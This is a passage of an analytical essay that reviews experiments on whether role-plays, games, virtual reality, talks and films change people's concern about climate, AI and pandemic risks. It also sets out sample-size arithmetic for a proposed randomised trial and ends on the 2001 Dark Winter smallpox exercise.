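Frances Culbertson's 1957 experiment is closer to a dozen people role-playing round a table than the one in which smokers acted opposite an experimenter. Small groups acted out a discussion about how to reduce tension as Black families moved into a community's housing areas, while other participants watched. Both players and observers became more favourable to integration, and the players changed significantly more. The observers are a demanding comparison group because they saw the same events for the same length of time.

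However, each of Culbertson's players had to develop a theme in favour of integration. They may have changed because of what they argued, as in the experiments by King and Janis, and not because they played a character. An exercise about an AI race, by contrast, has players on several sides. Alvar Elbing found in 1967 that people who played a role they agreed with became more extreme, while those who played the opposite role became more moderate. If that held for AI, shifts in opposite directions could leave the group's average view unchanged.

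Researchers have also compared role-play with discussion, and the results conflict. John and Carola Mann divided 72 graduate students into nine groups of eight. Six groups planned and acted scenes, and three held discussions. The role-players' ratings of one another rose more on qualities such as cooperativeness. In a second study, published in 1960, the Manns found that members of study groups improved more than role-players did. Neither study was about understanding a risk, but together they give little reason to assume that role-play will work better than discussion.

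The best evidence that roles change people comes from real roles. Seymour Lieberman surveyed 2,354 factory workers before 23 of them became foremen and 35 became union stewards. The future foremen hadn't especially favoured management, nor had the future stewards especially favoured the union, but each group became more favourable to its own side after the change of role. Foremen who lost the job tended to return to their old opinions. Lieberman's result may not extend to a four-hour game, because a real role brings different colleagues and duties and lasts for months, while a player's role ends at the debrief.

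### A climate disaster in 2121

In the largest recent trials, people played alone on a computer. Muradova and Beauvais (2025), in *Promoting Pro-environmental Beliefs and Behaviour*, tested a text game with 1,738 people in the United Kingdom and 1,290 in the United States. The player plays a future self about a century from now and chooses what to do during floods, wildfires, drought, coastal erosion and food shortages. Each disaster is set in a region where official reports make it plausible, so a British player who starts in London faces food shortages first. The game takes 17 to 20 minutes.

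The comparison group played a fantasy game of the same kind, in which a hero fights winged beasts on an invented island. Before playing, everyone in the British trial read half a page about climate change. In the American trial, some of the fantasy players did not read it, which made no difference to the results. Both games put the player in a first-person role, so Muradova and Beauvais tested the effect of adding a climate story to a role, not the effect of the role itself.

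Players of the climate game scored higher on empathic concern, by 0.26 in the UK and 0.21 in the US on a scale from 0 to 1. These are large effects for a short text, equal to 1.06 and 0.72 standard deviations (a measure of how much people usually differ). The players also felt sadder, guiltier, angrier and more helpless.

Their beliefs hardly changed. The climate players were no more convinced than the fantasy players that the climate is changing, that people are causing it or that it would harm them. Nor were they more supportive of fossil fuel taxes or renewable energy subsidies. In the UK, about 49 per cent of climate players were willing to sign a petition, compared with 48 per cent of fantasy players. The margin of error for this difference runs from about 3 points fewer to 5 points more, so a large effect is unlikely.

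Muradova and Beauvais report that the game made British players more willing to discuss climate change. Willingness rose in both groups after play, but it rose by 0.05 more among the climate players on a five-point scale, with a standard error of 0.04. This is weak evidence, as the difference isn't statistically significant by the usual standard. The paper is also inconsistent about the American trial. The results section reports a clear rise of 0.20 among American players, while the conclusion says that only the British sample showed the effect. A rise among the American players wouldn't by itself show that the climate game caused it, because the British players who fought winged beasts also became more willing to discuss the climate.

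The paper then uses causal mediation analysis to look for effects that might cancel out, dividing the game's total effect into a part that passes through empathy and a part that doesn't. In the UK, the part through empathy raised an index of climate beliefs by 0.52, while the rest of the game lowered it by 0.57. Empathy lowered willingness to sign the petition by 0.13, while the rest raised it by 0.14. American players showed the same opposing effects on beliefs, and empathy was again associated with less willingness to sign.

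These figures are less reliable than the comparison between the two games, because people were randomly assigned to a game but not to a level of empathy. People already worried about the climate probably feel more empathy while reading about a flood, and also have stronger beliefs about climate change whichever game they play. In the analysis, this could look like an effect of empathy. Since the total effect is about zero, the estimate of the remaining effect would then have to be negative to offset it.

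That would not explain the petition result, because worried people should be more willing to sign. Muradova and Beauvais suspect that hopelessness discourages people from acting, but they didn't test this. Their explanation is also hard to reconcile with their estimate that the game, apart from its effect through empathy, made people more willing to sign.

Advocates of embodiment think a player should own a decision and its consequences, but every story in the game ends badly whatever the player chooses. Muradova and Beauvais suggest trying a version in which the player can change what happens.

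### Virtual reality

Virtual reality lets researchers vary how physically present people feel in a story without changing the story. In *Building long-term empathy* (Herrera, Bailenson and colleagues, 2018), 117 people took the role of someone who becomes homeless in a 15-minute story. About half read the story and imagined it happening to them. The others experienced it in a headset, where they sold belongings to pay the rent, searched a car for a toothbrush and spent the night on a bus with strangers.

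Just after the session, the headset group reported more empathy and more distress, but these differences were gone in follow-ups over the next eight weeks. Attitudes to homeless people got worse in both groups, but more slowly in the headset group. The two groups offered similar amounts to a shelter. They also agreed equally with a proposal for affordable housing, so an organiser who only asked for opinions would have missed that the headset group was more likely to sign a petition for it. In that group, 49 of 60 people (82 per cent) signed, compared with 35 of 57 readers (61 per cent).

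In a second study of 439 people, Herrera and colleagues added an ordinary-screen version and a packet of facts and statistics. The three groups that took a homeless person's perspective reported more empathy than those who read the packet, and did not differ from one another. Headset users again signed the petition more often than readers of the story or people at the screen. Herrera and colleagues do not claim the same advantage over the packet in their summary. The packet had no story, so the higher empathy in the other groups might come from narrative rather than the first-person role.

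Martingano, Hererra and Konrath (2021) pooled earlier studies in *Virtual Reality Improves Emotional but Not Cognitive Empathy* and found that virtual reality made people feel more in response to others' experiences, but did not improve their understanding of what others think and feel. In their comparisons, it did no better than reading about people or imagining their experiences. They suggest that a vivid scene can arouse feeling automatically, whereas understanding takes effort. The NonProfit Times' *Virtual Reality Empathy Doesn't Have Staying Power* reports that understanding matters most for compassion towards people we cannot see, which would include most victims of a global catastrophe. By that reasoning, a player who has to work out a foreign minister's fears from a two-page briefing might learn more than one who sees the minister's office in a headset.

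Ventura, Badenes-Ribera and colleagues (2020) found nearly the reverse. Across nine samples, virtual reality improved perspective-taking by about half a standard deviation. Versions of their abstract differ on whether empathy rose significantly. With so few samples, one unusual study could change the average.

*The enemy's gaze*, a 2019 study of the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, is closer to the subject of many security exercises. Israeli participants who took a Palestinian perspective felt more empathy than a control group (3.84), and those who did so in virtual reality (4.76) felt no more empathy than those who used their imagination (4.93).

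An exercise needs players to understand several parties, and playing one role may not be enough for that. In *Virtual reality perspective-taking increases cognitive empathy for specific others* (van Loon, Bailenson and colleagues, 2018), 180 people each went through one of three virtual-reality sessions before playing economic games with a supposed partner. Some experienced part of a day as that partner, some experienced it as a different person, and the rest did something neutral. Only those who had experienced it as the partner became more inclined to take the partner's perspective. Someone who plays the American president may therefore understand that president better but the Chinese president no better than before. Most AI exercises also involve many competitors, and the review *Disrupting the “empathy machine”* (2022) cites evidence that taking competitors' perspectives can make people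 less empathetic towards them.

### Why the results differ

Acting as a cancer patient seemed to change smokers' behavior for more than a year, while playing through a century of simulated climate disasters didn't change people's beliefs. One obvious difference is that the climate players worked alone with a text, so nobody could bargain with them or disrupt their plans. That may matter, but the smokers didn't negotiate with anybody either. If the smoking result is real, a role-play can have a strong effect without a live opponent, though the smokers may have needed someone playing the doctor in person.

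The difference between personal and global risk seems to me more important. A smoker frightened of cancer can throw away her cigarettes that evening, and Janis and Mann's last scene, about the causes of the disease, pointed her towards doing so. Someone frightened by a drought in 2121 has no comparable remedy, and global catastrophes are more like the drought. An exercise that ends with the loss of a city might work better with a scene in which the players learn what they could have done.

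Strong existing beliefs partly explain the climate result. British players of the fantasy game already averaged 4.31 out of 5 on whether the climate is changing, so the climate game had little room to raise that score. But they averaged only 2.76 on whether climate change would harm them personally, and the climate game hardly changed that. About half of them also declined to sign the petition, so signatures had room to rise too. Fewer people have firm views about AI or engineered pandemics, so a similar story about those risks might shift beliefs more, though this is a guess and the shift could just as easily be towards false beliefs.

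Study size may also explain much of the difference in results. With 14 actors and 12 listeners, Janis and Mann had an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect only if it was larger than a full standard deviation. A study that small tends to exaggerate any effect it detects, because a moderate effect reaches significance only if chance inflates the estimate. The British climate trial could reliably detect an effect as small as about 0.13 standard deviations. Streltzer and Koch's replication makes chance a less likely explanation for the smoking result, but it included only 30 women.

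### The missing experiment

None of these experiments compares people who play a role in a live exercise about a global catastrophe with people who go through the same events without a role. Stanford University's planned *Cascading Polycrisis Showdown 2040* could have come close. It called for 25 people to spend seven hours in an emergency operations centre, with each hour standing for a day. They would face runaway AI, a pandemic, climate collapse, a world war and a stock market crash, without their phones and with only field rations to eat. The project has since produced a quantitative model of such crises, described in *Quantitative scenarios for cascading risks in AI, climate, synthetic bio, and financial markets by 2075*, but no results from the role-play appear to be public.

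The organisers planned to stream the event live, so they would have had an audience watching the same crisis as the players. Comparing the two groups would have been informative only if the organisers had randomly assigned people to play or watch, but the players had applied with a paragraph on why they should join.

A researcher could fix this by recruiting twenty people for each session and randomly assigning ten to play and ten to watch from the next room with the same briefings, including the secret ones. In some sessions, a second table of ten would replace the observers and face the same crises and the same kinds of decisions, but as themselves rather than in a role. Everyone would privately estimate the risk before and after the session, explain why one of the governments acted as it did, and decide whether to give up something of value, such as part of their fee, to reduce the risk.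 The researcher should also assign the players' roles at random, to see whether players on opposite sides leave with different opinions.

If playing raises concern by 0.3 standard deviations more than watching does, a researcher would need about 175 players and 175 observers, or 18 sessions, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. The second table would require roughly another 18 sessions. Three facilitators ran 43 games of Intelligence Rising in under four years, so a group that already runs exercises could run a study of this size.

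## Do exercises work better than talks, texts and films?

An organiser choosing how to brief a group of officials needs to know whether a role-play would do more for them than a good speaker, a report or a documentary, all of which are cheaper. She doesn't need to know which part of the role-play produces the effect. World Climate, a mock climate negotiation, comes closest to providing figures for comparing these formats.

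### A World Climate session

Rooney-Varga, Sterman and colleagues (2018), in *Combining role-play with interactive simulation to motivate informed climate action*, studied 39 sessions held between September 2015 and October 2017. The paper reports 2,042 participants in eight countries, although its list of sessions names nine countries. Participants ranged in age from 11 to over 75 and included pupils at a New Jersey middle school, executives on a business course at MIT and members of a Massachusetts garden club federation.

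A session lasts 1.5 to 3 hours. The participants form six delegations: the United States, the European Union, China, India, other developed countries and other developing countries. Each delegation gets a two-page memo about its emissions, public opinion and negotiating goals. The facilitator, playing a senior United Nations official, gives a short talk on climate change and asks for an agreement that keeps warming well below 2°C by 2100.

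The delegations then bargain face to face. Each decides how its fossil fuel emissions will change over the century, how much it will do about forests, and how much money it will pay into a climate fund or ask from it. A delegate from each announces its pledge in a short speech. The facilitator types the pledges into a climate model called C-ROADS, which shows the resulting temperature, sea level and ocean acidity in about a second.

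In the researchers' experience, the first round always falls short. The pledges often resemble those that governments made in Paris, which would lead to about 3.3°C of warming. In many first rounds, emissions peak between 2030 and 2040 and then fall slightly. The result often surprises participants, who expect the carbon dioxide in the air to fall as well.

The facilitator explains the result by comparing the atmosphere to a bathtub. Emissions run in through the tap, and the oceans and plants drain some of them away, but the tap runs about twice as fast as the drain. If 10 litres a minute flow in and 5 flow out, turning the tap down to 8 still adds 3 litres a minute. The water stops rising only when the two flows are equal. The facilitator also shows maps of the coastal cities that would flood. The delegations then negotiate again, and a third time if the schedule allows, before a debrief.

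### What changed after the session

Participants filled in a questionnaire before the session and another after it, usually within a few days. Rooney-Varga and colleagues put every answer on a scale from 0 to 1. They measured each gain as an effect size, which is the average change divided by the standard deviation of the scores.

| What the questions measured | Before | After | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
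| Knowing that people are the main cause of climate change | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.27 |
| Knowing its effects, such as heat waves and extinctions | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.35 |
| Understanding the bathtub | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Urgency (worry, fear, anger, guilt, personal importance) | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.38 |
| Hope | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| Intention to act | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.28 |

All six gains are very unlikely to be due to chance, even after a strict correction for the paper's 104 statistical tests, but they are modest. The paper calls an effect size of 0.3 small and 0.5 medium, and the gains in hope and intention fall just short of 0.3. Only a third of participants got the bathtub question right beforehand, and half got it right after the facilitator had explained it to them, which is real progress on an idea that many people with scientific training get wrong.

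Urgency and hope rose together, which is unusual and should encourage communicators who worry that frightening people makes them give up. One high school student in Miami wrote of feeling "alarmed but hopeful". Participants watched the consequences of their own pledges appear on the screen, and the researchers suspect that they don't resist the fear because nobody has lectured them into it. That explanation fits the argument that owning a decision makes it persuasive, but the study did not test it.

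The average combines very different results for participants who arrived with little sense of urgency and those who arrived with a lot. Among the third with the lowest initial scores, urgency rose from 0.59 to 0.69 (effect size 0.86). Among the third with the highest, it went from 0.88 to 0.87. Rooney-Varga and colleagues conclude that the scores of people who were already worried had little room to rise, and that the simulation works well on people who start out unconcerned.

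Regression to the mean may explain part of this. People's answers vary a little from day to day, so a group picked for its low scores includes some people who happened to answer low that day and will score higher next time, whatever happens in between. A group picked for its high scores will drift down for the same reason. Suppose the session raised everyone's urgency by the same amount, *g*, and this drift, *r*, was equally large in both groups. Then *g* + *r* = 0.10 for the unworried and *g* − *r* = −0.01 for the worried, which gives a gain of 0.045 and a drift of 0.055. That gain is close to the 0.05 that the whole sample showed. The figures are therefore compatible with a session that affected the worried and the unworried equally, and more than half of the rise among the unworried may come from how the researchers picked the group.

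### Urgency, knowledge and the free market

The study's best-known finding is that participants whose sense of urgency or hope rose more also tended to report a larger rise in their intention to act, while gains in knowledge had no significant association with intention. The standardised coefficient for urgency was 0.34, meaning that a person whose urgency rose by one standard deviation more than average would be expected to show a rise in intention 0.34 standard deviations larger. The coefficient for hope was 0.19. The desire to learn more was also associated with urgency and hope, but not significantly with gains in knowledge.

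This counts against the information deficit assumption that people fail to act because they lack facts. But participants rated their urgency and intention on the same form, minutes apart, and someone who had enjoyed the afternoon might well have rated both a little higher. Enthusiasm wouldn't have helped them answer the knowledge questions, which have right answers. Most participants also already knew the effects of climate change, so there was little new knowledge of that kind to analyze. The bathtub question is better evidence, since many people learned the answer but showed no greater intention to act than those who didn't.

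Knowledge may matter indirectly. People who learned more about the effects of climate change also became more worried, and those who were already worried learned more. Rooney-Varga and colleagues interpret this as a feedback in which concern motivates learning and learning adds to concern. The idea is sensible, but a survey with only two time points can't show whether concern or learning came first.

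The researchers also looked at Americans who opposed government regulation of the free market, a view that often goes with doubts about climate change. They made up 40 per cent of the American participants and gave 162 usable sets of answers. The share who said that people are the main cause of climate change rose from 65 to 83 per cent, and their urgency rose from 0.70 to 0.77. The paper gives the effect size for urgency as 0.62 in the text and 0.50 in a table, and for intention as 0.41 and 0.36. By either set of figures, these participants gained at least as much as the rest.

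According to the paper, opponents of regulation did not differ significantly from supporters after the exercise. But with 104 tests, the threshold for statistical significance was strict, and a gap remained. Afterwards, 82 per cent of opponents accepted the human cause of climate change, compared with 91 per cent of supporters. Most of the opponents had also accepted it beforehand. The result is encouraging about people with conservative economic views who come to a classroom or workshop, but it is much weaker evidence about committed deniers, few of whom took part.

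### What a comparison group would have shown

Only 42 per cent of participants gave usable answers both before and after the session. The rest skipped a questionnaire, left too much of it blank, had played before, or gave before and after answers that couldn't be matched. Those who completed both questionnaires had been keener to act from the start. Sessions with poor response rates didn't give different results, however. Gains were also similar among the 44 per cent of participants who attended because a course on another subject required it, so the gains aren't confined to volunteers.

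None of these checks can replace a comparison group. A World Climate session contains a good deal of ordinary teaching, including a talk with slides, the bathtub explanation and the flood maps, and the study cannot separate the effect of this teaching from that of the negotiation. If a lecture with the same slides had raised urgency by 0.30 standard deviations, the negotiation would account for only 0.08 of the 0.38 increase, but it would account for nearly all of it if the lecture had raised urgency by 0.05. Filling in a questionnaire about climate change may also have primed people to take the subject seriously, and many of the facilitators belonged to the project's own team.

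Rooney-Varga and colleagues acknowledge the gap and propose a comparison with traditional communication, along with a test in which some participants skip the first questionnaire. They also say earlier research shows that lectures and presentations have little effect. If that were reliably true, the missing lecture group would hardly matter, because its result would be predictable. That is a bold assumption, and an evening at Harvard gives some reason to doubt it.

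Evaluations of other climate games can be weaker still. Faranda, Taligrot and colleagues (2026) did an exploratory evaluation of ClimarisQ, a web and mobile game about climate decisions, using a questionnaire that people filled in after playing. This can show whether players liked the game and what they think they learned, but there are no answers from before the game for comparison.

### An evening at Harvard

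On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky about the danger of superhuman AI. He talked for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Kestin had collected objections beforehand. He asked, for example, whether language models might be easier to align than earlier kinds of AI because they learn from human writing.

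*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the audience's opinions before and after the event. Of the roughly 180 people who came, 89 answered matching surveys both times. The main question was how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. Respondents chose one of seven probability ranges, such as 20 to 40 per cent.

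Of the 89 people, 29 gave a higher estimate after the one-hour session, 6 gave a lower one and 54 (61 per cent) didn't change. The mean rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. The median rose more, from the range around 50 per cent to the range around 70 per cent. It is the 45th of the 89 answers in order and can only jump from one range to the next, so a few people near the middle changing their minds can move it by 20 points.

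The newcomers moved most.

| How much people had heard about the risk | Number | Went up | Went down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Before the event, these groups gave similar estimates. Afterwards, the people who knew least tended to give the highest estimates, and their confidence had risen most. Kestin and Soares take the extra confidence as a sign that people had updated their beliefs and felt clearer about them. A sceptic could say that an hour with a persuasive speaker had made beginners more confident than they should have been. Only two of the ten experts changed their answers, so the fall in the experts' row means little, but the general pattern is a reminder that talks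 can plant an impression as well as games can.

This audience was unusual. In 2023, AI researchers gave a median answer of 5 per cent to a similar question that did not assume companies would be unimpeded, whereas the Harvard audience started at 50 per cent. Before the talk, 93 per cent of the audience already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Afterwards 96 per cent agreed, though the share who agreed strongly rose from 73 to 85 per cent. People who had just listened to Soares may also have felt some pressure to agree with him, even though they answered anonymously. He is also one of the study's two authors, and this study, too, had no comparison group.

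Even so, a talk and a conversation seem to have changed how most of the newcomers answered. That is hard to reconcile with the view that people take a catastrophe seriously only after they have acted it out.

### Choosing between messages

In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 written messages about AI on 1,063 Americans. There were three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each respondent answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time. Each person would see a message about three times, alongside different messages each time.

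Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall and was among the two weakest themes for most groups of respondents. The researchers, several of whom work for organisations that campaign on AI, recommend talking to the public about harms that feel close.

The method is good at ranking messages but cannot show whether any of them works. One message would come first and another last whether all 18 alarmed people or none changed how worried they were. Respondents also got only a sentence or two of new information about extinction, whereas Soares had an hour and an opponent to answer.

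The ranking may be more useful to exercise designers as advice about where to begin. Players of Intelligence Rising tended to start with everyday worries and reach catastrophe later, and a scenario that opens with layoffs in the players' own town would follow the same order. The test doesn't show that people would stay engaged when the scenario moved on to catastrophe.

Trippenbach and colleagues also count some films as successes, including *The Day After*, a 1983 drama about nuclear war, and *An Inconvenient Truth*, the 2006 climate documentary. They argue that *The Day After* affected people in a way that warnings of extinction from AI do not, because many viewers in 1983 remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War and everyone had seen pictures of Hiroshima. If they are right, a film about AI would be less likely to affect people, and so, presumably, would a game.

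### Why nobody can rank these results

The results from World Climate and the Harvard talk are not directly comparable because they measure different things. Urgency about the climate rose by 5 points out of 100 after World Climate, and the estimated probability of an AI catastrophe rose by 6.4 points after the talk. The talk's increase was slightly larger and took less time, but this doesn't show that the talk worked better.

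Using effect sizes reverses the order, making the role-play's gain the larger one. World Climate's gain in urgency was 0.38 standard deviations. Kestin and Soares don't give a standard deviation, but if it was 25 to 30 points, which is plausible for estimates that ran from under 5 to over 95 per cent, their audience's gain was between 0.21 and 0.26. Neither order means much, because it depends on the choice of units.

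The two studies also measured different things. The urgency measure combined worry, guilt, anger and personal importance, while the Harvard participants estimated a probability. A person can become much more upset about a risk without thinking it any likelier, and given the earlier arithmetic on staged disasters, this may be the more reasonable response to an exercise. Many of the World Climate participants were students whose course required them to attend, while the people at Harvard had chosen to attend an evening event about catastrophic risk. Nearly all the World Climate participants were already familiar with climate change, so their opinions had had years to settle.

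The two studies can't show which format works better, because they covered different risks, tested different audiences and asked different questions, and no statistical adjustment can correct for that. With the audiences swapped, Soares might have bored a class of 14-year-olds, and the Harvard audience might have come to a climate negotiation already so worried that their scores couldn't rise. The message test isn't comparable with either study because it measured preference, not change.

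### Games against ordinary teaching

Researchers in education have run many of the comparisons that are missing for catastrophic risks. *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Instructional Effectiveness of Computer-Based Simulation Games* (Traci Sitzmann, 2011) combined 65 studies that compared learning from a simulation game with learning from something else. The players scored 11 per cent higher on factual knowledge, 14 per cent higher on skills and 20 per cent higher on confidence in their own ability.

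People who played games learned more than people taught passively, such as through a lecture, but less than people who worked actively with the material, for instance through discussion or exercises. Games also worked better as a supplement to other teaching than as a replacement for it. Sitzmann found strong signs that studies with disappointing results had gone unpublished, so the average advantage reported for games is probably too high.

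*A Meta-Analysis of the Cognitive and Motivational Effects of Serious Games* (Pieter Wouters and colleagues, 2013) found that people learned more from serious games than from conventional teaching, by 0.29 standard deviations. Games did better when people played in groups, over several sessions, and with other teaching alongside. Surprisingly, games were not significantly more motivating than conventional teaching. *Digital Games, Design, and Learning* (Douglas Clark, Emily Tanner-Smith and Stephen Killingsworth, 2016) found that digital games had an advantage of 0.33 standard deviations over teaching without games.

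Three reviews found similar averages, so games can probably teach somewhat better than a passive lesson. But most of the games were on computers, and they taught subjects with right answers, such as mathematics or how to operate a machine. A role-play about an AI race is meant to change how seriously people take a risk that experts disagree about. In World Climate, knowledge, unlike the other outcomes, had no detectable link with the intention to act, so a method could be better at teaching facts but no better at producing concern, or the reverse.

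Sitzmann's result about active teaching matters most for anyone planning a comparison. A role-play will look good next to a dull lecture, but a skilled speaker who sets problems, takes votes and lets people argue could erase the difference without characters, dice or a technology tree.

### The state of evaluation for AI exercises

No published study appears to have compared an AI catastrophe exercise with a talk, a text or a film. A simpler test is to ask players the same questions before and after an exercise, but few results from such surveys are public.

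Intelligence Rising comes closest to being an exception. CSER says that the team surveys players before and after the game, observes them during play, and has used the results in a series of papers to be published "shortly". In October 2024, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues cited the study of players as forthcoming work by Mani and others. Two years later, no results from the player surveys appear to be public. The delay may have ordinary causes, but it means that the exercise with the longest record and an explicit aim of making AI risk feel more plausible still has no public figures on whether it succeeds.

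RAND has enough players for a large study. Girven, writing for RAND's AI project, counted 52 runs of nine crisis scenarios in about a year, or more than 1,400 player-hours. At two hours a session, that is about 700 seats. Two extra questions, asked before and after each session, would have taken each player about a minute.

Smaller projects have mostly relied on conversations with players for evidence. In December 2024 the Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences held a three-hour game for 30 students and staff, who played countries and technology companies while an environmental activist and an investigative journalist made trouble for them. HvA's *Age of Intelligence*, the university's account of the day, draws on interviews with players, one of whom said morals slip easily when there are material goals to reach. The university promises a later post on how players' understanding of AI ethics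 changed.

Solyst, Nakigozi and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Transformational Games to Support Socio-ethical Reasoning about Generative AI*, did question players before and after, though about biased images rather than catastrophe. Sixteen girls aged 13 to 18 played two short games with an image generator. In one, a secret agent tried to make the picture less diverse by adding words to a shared prompt without the others noticing. Before playing, 7 of the 16 disagreed with the statement that bias in AI is not harmful. Afterwards, 13 disagreed.

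That change is striking, but such changes are hard to interpret. The games were part of a five-day workshop, and the staff taught a lesson on stereotypes and algorithmic bias before the second game. The designers hoped the secret agent game would teach that some bias is necessary and only some is harmful, but the question couldn't distinguish a girl who had learned this from one who had decided that all bias is bad. For the other game, the girls judged pictures of doctors and nurses before playing and pictures of executives and their assistants afterwards, so the second set may just have looked worse.

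Otherwise there is testimony such as Adler's, and people who come away unmoved from an exercise seldom write an essay about it.

### A trial that would settle it

The trial would randomly assign people to a role-play or a talk on the same risk, with the same facts and the same amount of time. Participants would have to agree to attend either one before learning their assignment. Otherwise, people who dislike acting would drop out of only the role-play group.

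Matching the length of the exercise is difficult because even the shortened Intelligence Rising lasts about three hours, which is too long for a lecture. A fair comparison would be a three-hour seminar with a talk, part of a documentary, a break and a long discussion. The organisers should make the seminar as good as they can because, given Sitzmann's findings, doing better than a poor lecture would prove very little.

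Matching the content takes more care because players learn from events in the game, such as a rival stealing the new system, as well as from the briefing. The seminar would need to describe a similar theft. The researchers could record a few games in advance and have the speaker recount one. Each facilitator should lead both kinds of session, so that their charm benefits both equally. Somebody who didn't design the game should analyse the results.

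The trial should choose one main outcome in advance and measure several others. It could borrow the risk estimate, the explanation of a government's decision and the costly choice from the proposed experiment on roles, as long as whoever marks the explanations doesn't know which session each person attended. It could add:

- an estimate of how bad a catastrophe would be, separate from its probability
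- how much the person cares about the risk compared with other public problems
- a quiz on facts, including one thing the game deliberately exaggerates, to see who absorbed it

The exaggerated fact would test the sceptics' concern. If players leave more worried but also more convinced of something false, the organisers will know that the exercise is better at persuading people than informing them. A third group would only answer the questionnaires, to show how much opinions change with the news. Everyone would answer again about three months later, because an effect that disappears by then is much less useful to the organisers.

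How many people would this take? The estimate of 175 players and 175 observers for the experiment on roles came from a standard formula for the number needed in each group:

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ *d*²

where *d* is the difference in standard deviations, and 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the usual 5 per cent significance level and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference. The teaching studies suggest that 0.3 would be a reasonable hope here too, which gives the same 175 people in each group.

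That would be enough if people reacted independently, but twelve people who play together share a facilitator, a run of luck and an ending. If their game finishes in a nuclear war, all twelve may leave more worried than twelve others whose treaty held. The within-group correlation is the share of the variation in people's answers that comes from which group they were in. It raises the number of people needed by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1) × the correlation, where *m* is the size of the group. For groups of 12 and a correlation of 0.1, that factor is 1 + 11 × 0.1 = 2.1, so the trial needs about 368 people on each side, or 31 games and 31 seminars.

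| People per session who answer | Within-group correlation | Multiply by | People on each side | Sessions on each side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | 1 | 175 | 15 |
| 12 | 0.05 | 1.55 | 272 | 23 |
| 12 | 0.1 | 2.1 | 368 | 31 |
| 12 | 0.2 | 3.2 | 560 | 47 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 1.4 | 245 | 49 |

The last row shows what happens if people don't return their questionnaires. In World Climate, 42 per cent of participants gave usable answers. At that rate, or about 5 out of 12, the trial would need 49 sessions on each side. Paying people to answer the final questionnaire would be much cheaper than running 18 more games.

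The real correlation for AI exercises is unknown because nobody has published the data needed to calculate it. A team that already runs games could estimate it from its next ten by asking players a few questions and recording which game each person played in. The correlation could be high because games end so differently.

Sixty-two sessions is a lot for a university department, but RAND ran 52 in about a year. The hardest part might be finding 736 people worth persuading. Students would be easy to recruit, but the organiser with twelve officials would reasonably ask whether students react as ministers do.

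Even if a role-play affects each person more than a talk does, the better choice depends on the audience. Suppose the talk raises concern by 0.2 standard deviations and the role-play by 0.5. A speaker who fills a hall with 180 people, as Soares did, produces 180 × 0.2 = 36 units of concern in an evening, while a facilitator with 12 players produces 6 and would need six games to match the talk. The talk is therefore far better for a campaign that wants to reach the public, but the role-play is better for a cabinet of 12, because those 12 make the decisions and a talk would have no one else to reach.

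## Do the effects last and reach decisions?

A role-play for twelve ministers is worth the expense only if they are still concerned when they next have a decision to make, act on that concern, and change what their government does as a result. Each step requires different evidence. Researchers can use a second questionnaire weeks later to find out whether an opinion lasted. To show that an exercise changed a policy, a historian needs minutes, budgets and contracts, and must also check whether other events that year could explain the change.

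### Weeks and months later

Few researchers have followed up with players. World Climate participants usually answered their second questionnaire within days, and nobody appears to have published players' opinions from months after an exercise on AI, nuclear war or engineered pandemics.

Research on teaching suggests that factual learning from games lasts fairly well. In Sitzmann's review, people who learned from simulation games retained 9 per cent more than people who learned in other ways. Wouters and colleagues found that games had an advantage of 0.36 standard deviations on delayed tests, slightly more than on tests straight after teaching. But a player's concern about an AI race can fade within a week, even if they remember for years how one works.

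Worry seems to fade after films. Rachel Howell (2011) surveyed British viewers of *The Age of Stupid*, a climate film set in a ruined 2055. They left the cinema more concerned, more motivated to act and more confident that they could make a difference, but 10 to 14 weeks later these increases had disappeared. Jessica Nolan (2010) found that people were more willing to cut their emissions just after seeing *An Inconvenient Truth*, but that a month later this willingness had not necessarily led them to act.

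Advocates of role-play would expect players to do better than viewers, and the smokers who acted as cancer patients were still smoking less than the listeners after 18 months. David Broockman and Joshua Kalla (2016) studied a more political case, doorstep conversations in Miami. Canvassers spent about ten minutes asking voters to recall a time when others had judged them for being different, and to connect it with the experience of transgender people. The voters' prejudice fell, and the difference lasted at least three months. Because the voters were talking about their own lives and not playing anyone else, the result supports a good debrief at least as much as it supports playing a role.

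How long an effect needs to last depends on the decision. Suppose a session raises concern by 0.38 standard deviations, as World Climate did for urgency, and half the remaining gain disappears each month. After three months, only about 0.05 is left. That loss hardly matters if a minister votes on a budget next week, but it matters a great deal if the decision is a treaty that takes five years to negotiate. Then the minister would have to do something in the first few weeks that outlasts the concern, such as creating a post or signing a contract.

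### Dark Winter and the smallpox vaccine

In *Dark Winter and the Spring of 1972*, Barrett (2006) calls Dark Winter one of the most influential simulations of a deliberate epidemic. It took place at Andrews Air Force Base, near Washington, on 22 and 23 June 2001. About a dozen players acted as the National Security Council. Sam Nunn, a former senator, played the president, James Woolsey, a former CIA director, played the head of the CIA, and Frank Keating, the governor of Oklahoma, played himself. The organisers wanted to raise awareness and prompt action. Lakoff writes in *Unprepared* that they chose these players partly because current officials would be likely to believe them afterwards.

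CIDRAP's *In simulated smallpox attack, vaccine shortage crippled national response* (2002) describes the scenario. Terrorists release smallpox in three shopping malls and infect 3,000 people, and the government has 12 million doses of vaccine. By the sixth day of the outbreak there are 2,000 cases in 15 states. By the thirteenth there are 16,000, and no vaccine is left. Experts tell the council that in the worst case 3 million people could fall ill and 1 million could die.

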